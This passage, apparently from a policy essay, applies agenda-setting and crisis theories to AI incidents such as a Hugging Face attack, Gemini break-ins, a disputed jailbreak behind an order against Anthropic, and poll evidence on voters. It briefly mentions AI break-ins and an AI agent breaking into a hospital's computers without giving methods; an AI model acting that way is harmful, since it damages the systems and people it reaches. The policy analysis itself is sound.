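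Kingdon's problem, policy and political streams explain why bills appeared quickly but stalled. After the Hugging Face attack, the problem was obvious and proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act were available, but the president opposed federal regulation. The Democrats' victory in November changes part of the political stream, but the president can still veto bills. In Australia, a policy was already under way when the Medicare breach supplied a problem for it to address.

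The incidents also resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez, because nobody could photograph the damage. Several fail Birkland's test of simultaneous discovery. For example, Google had about seven weeks to prepare its account of the Gemini break-ins before the public heard of them. The focusing-event account does not settle whether a long series of small incidents has the same effect as one large incident or leads people to ignore them.

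In Maor's terms, the June order behind the Anthropic shutdown has some marks of overreaction, because it cut off customers worldwide over a jailbreak whose seriousness the two sides disputed. The response to the break-ins looks like underreaction, because there was still no reporting duty after July. But vulnerability to voters poorly explains the June order, because the government sent it as a private letter. Two other factors seem more relevant: the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic, and the order would mostly hurt the company and its customers. In the table's terms, *F* was low for the officials who decided.

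Canada's prompt statement about the attempts on its archive does not help distinguish between the accounts, because speaking early was both good crisis management and self-protection. Applying the theories to past events often raises this problem. Fear of blame can explain both a shutdown and a refusal to order one if the analyst is free enough to guess at motives. The theories' predictions would be more convincing if somebody recorded them before the next incident.

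### Fear as a source of power

A false alarm can also be useful to somebody. *The politics of crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008) describes crises as contests in which leaders and their critics put forward "frames" and "counterframes", rival accounts of matters such as how serious an event is. An official who wants new powers will tend to stress the danger, while a company that wants to avoid regulation will call the same event a minor technical failure.

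Crises also encourage centralisation, because many people assume that a response works better when a few leaders control it, and emergency laws often give them that control. Leaders may then gain real power because of a danger that was exaggerated. NSDD-145, the directive that followed *WarGames*, gave the NSA so large a role in civilian computer security that Congress reversed much of the directive. The June order against Anthropic also gave the administration influence over future releases.

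Large companies can also benefit from fear, because they can afford to comply with new rules more easily than their smaller rivals. The six companies that set standards together under the White House accord could, in good faith, choose safe practices that are much easier for them to follow than for a start-up or a university.

Legislation so far gives limited support to the suspicion that established AI companies are writing rules against their rivals. California's fines and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act both spare smaller developers, and reporting an incident costs far less than training a large model. There would be more reason for suspicion if a government required an expensive licence to build a model, or let established companies decide who got a licence.

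A warning can be true even if someone could exploit it. OpenAI may profit from regulation and still be right that developers should report break-ins. Officials can check the claim against the logs and ask whether the proposed power would have helped in the incident used to justify it.

### How voters judge the response

By November, 57 per cent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23 per cent said he had handled it well, according to a University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK. But the question covered AI in general, including jobs and data centres, and Americans' views of a president's performance on almost any subject depend heavily on whether they support his party. The poll doesn't show that 57 per cent wanted a shutdown law, or that they were thinking of Hugging Face.

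That poll fits fairly well with the AP-NORC poll, in which a large majority wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Together the polls suggest that a leader who does nothing could lose public support. A leader could respond with a reporting requirement, or with a dramatic order that achieves less.

Pearlman reports that the August survey by JWS Research in Australia found 28 per cent of people conflicted about AI and 10 per cent unsure. JWS ran the survey before the public knew about the Medicare breach, so it shows how people felt about AI before ministers had to explain the breach, not whether voters thought ministers had handled it well.

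Voters may also give officials less reason to act early. In presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on disaster prevention. If voters judge AI policy the same way, a minister will get more credit for a firm speech after an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers than for paying someone to read incoming reports beforehand.
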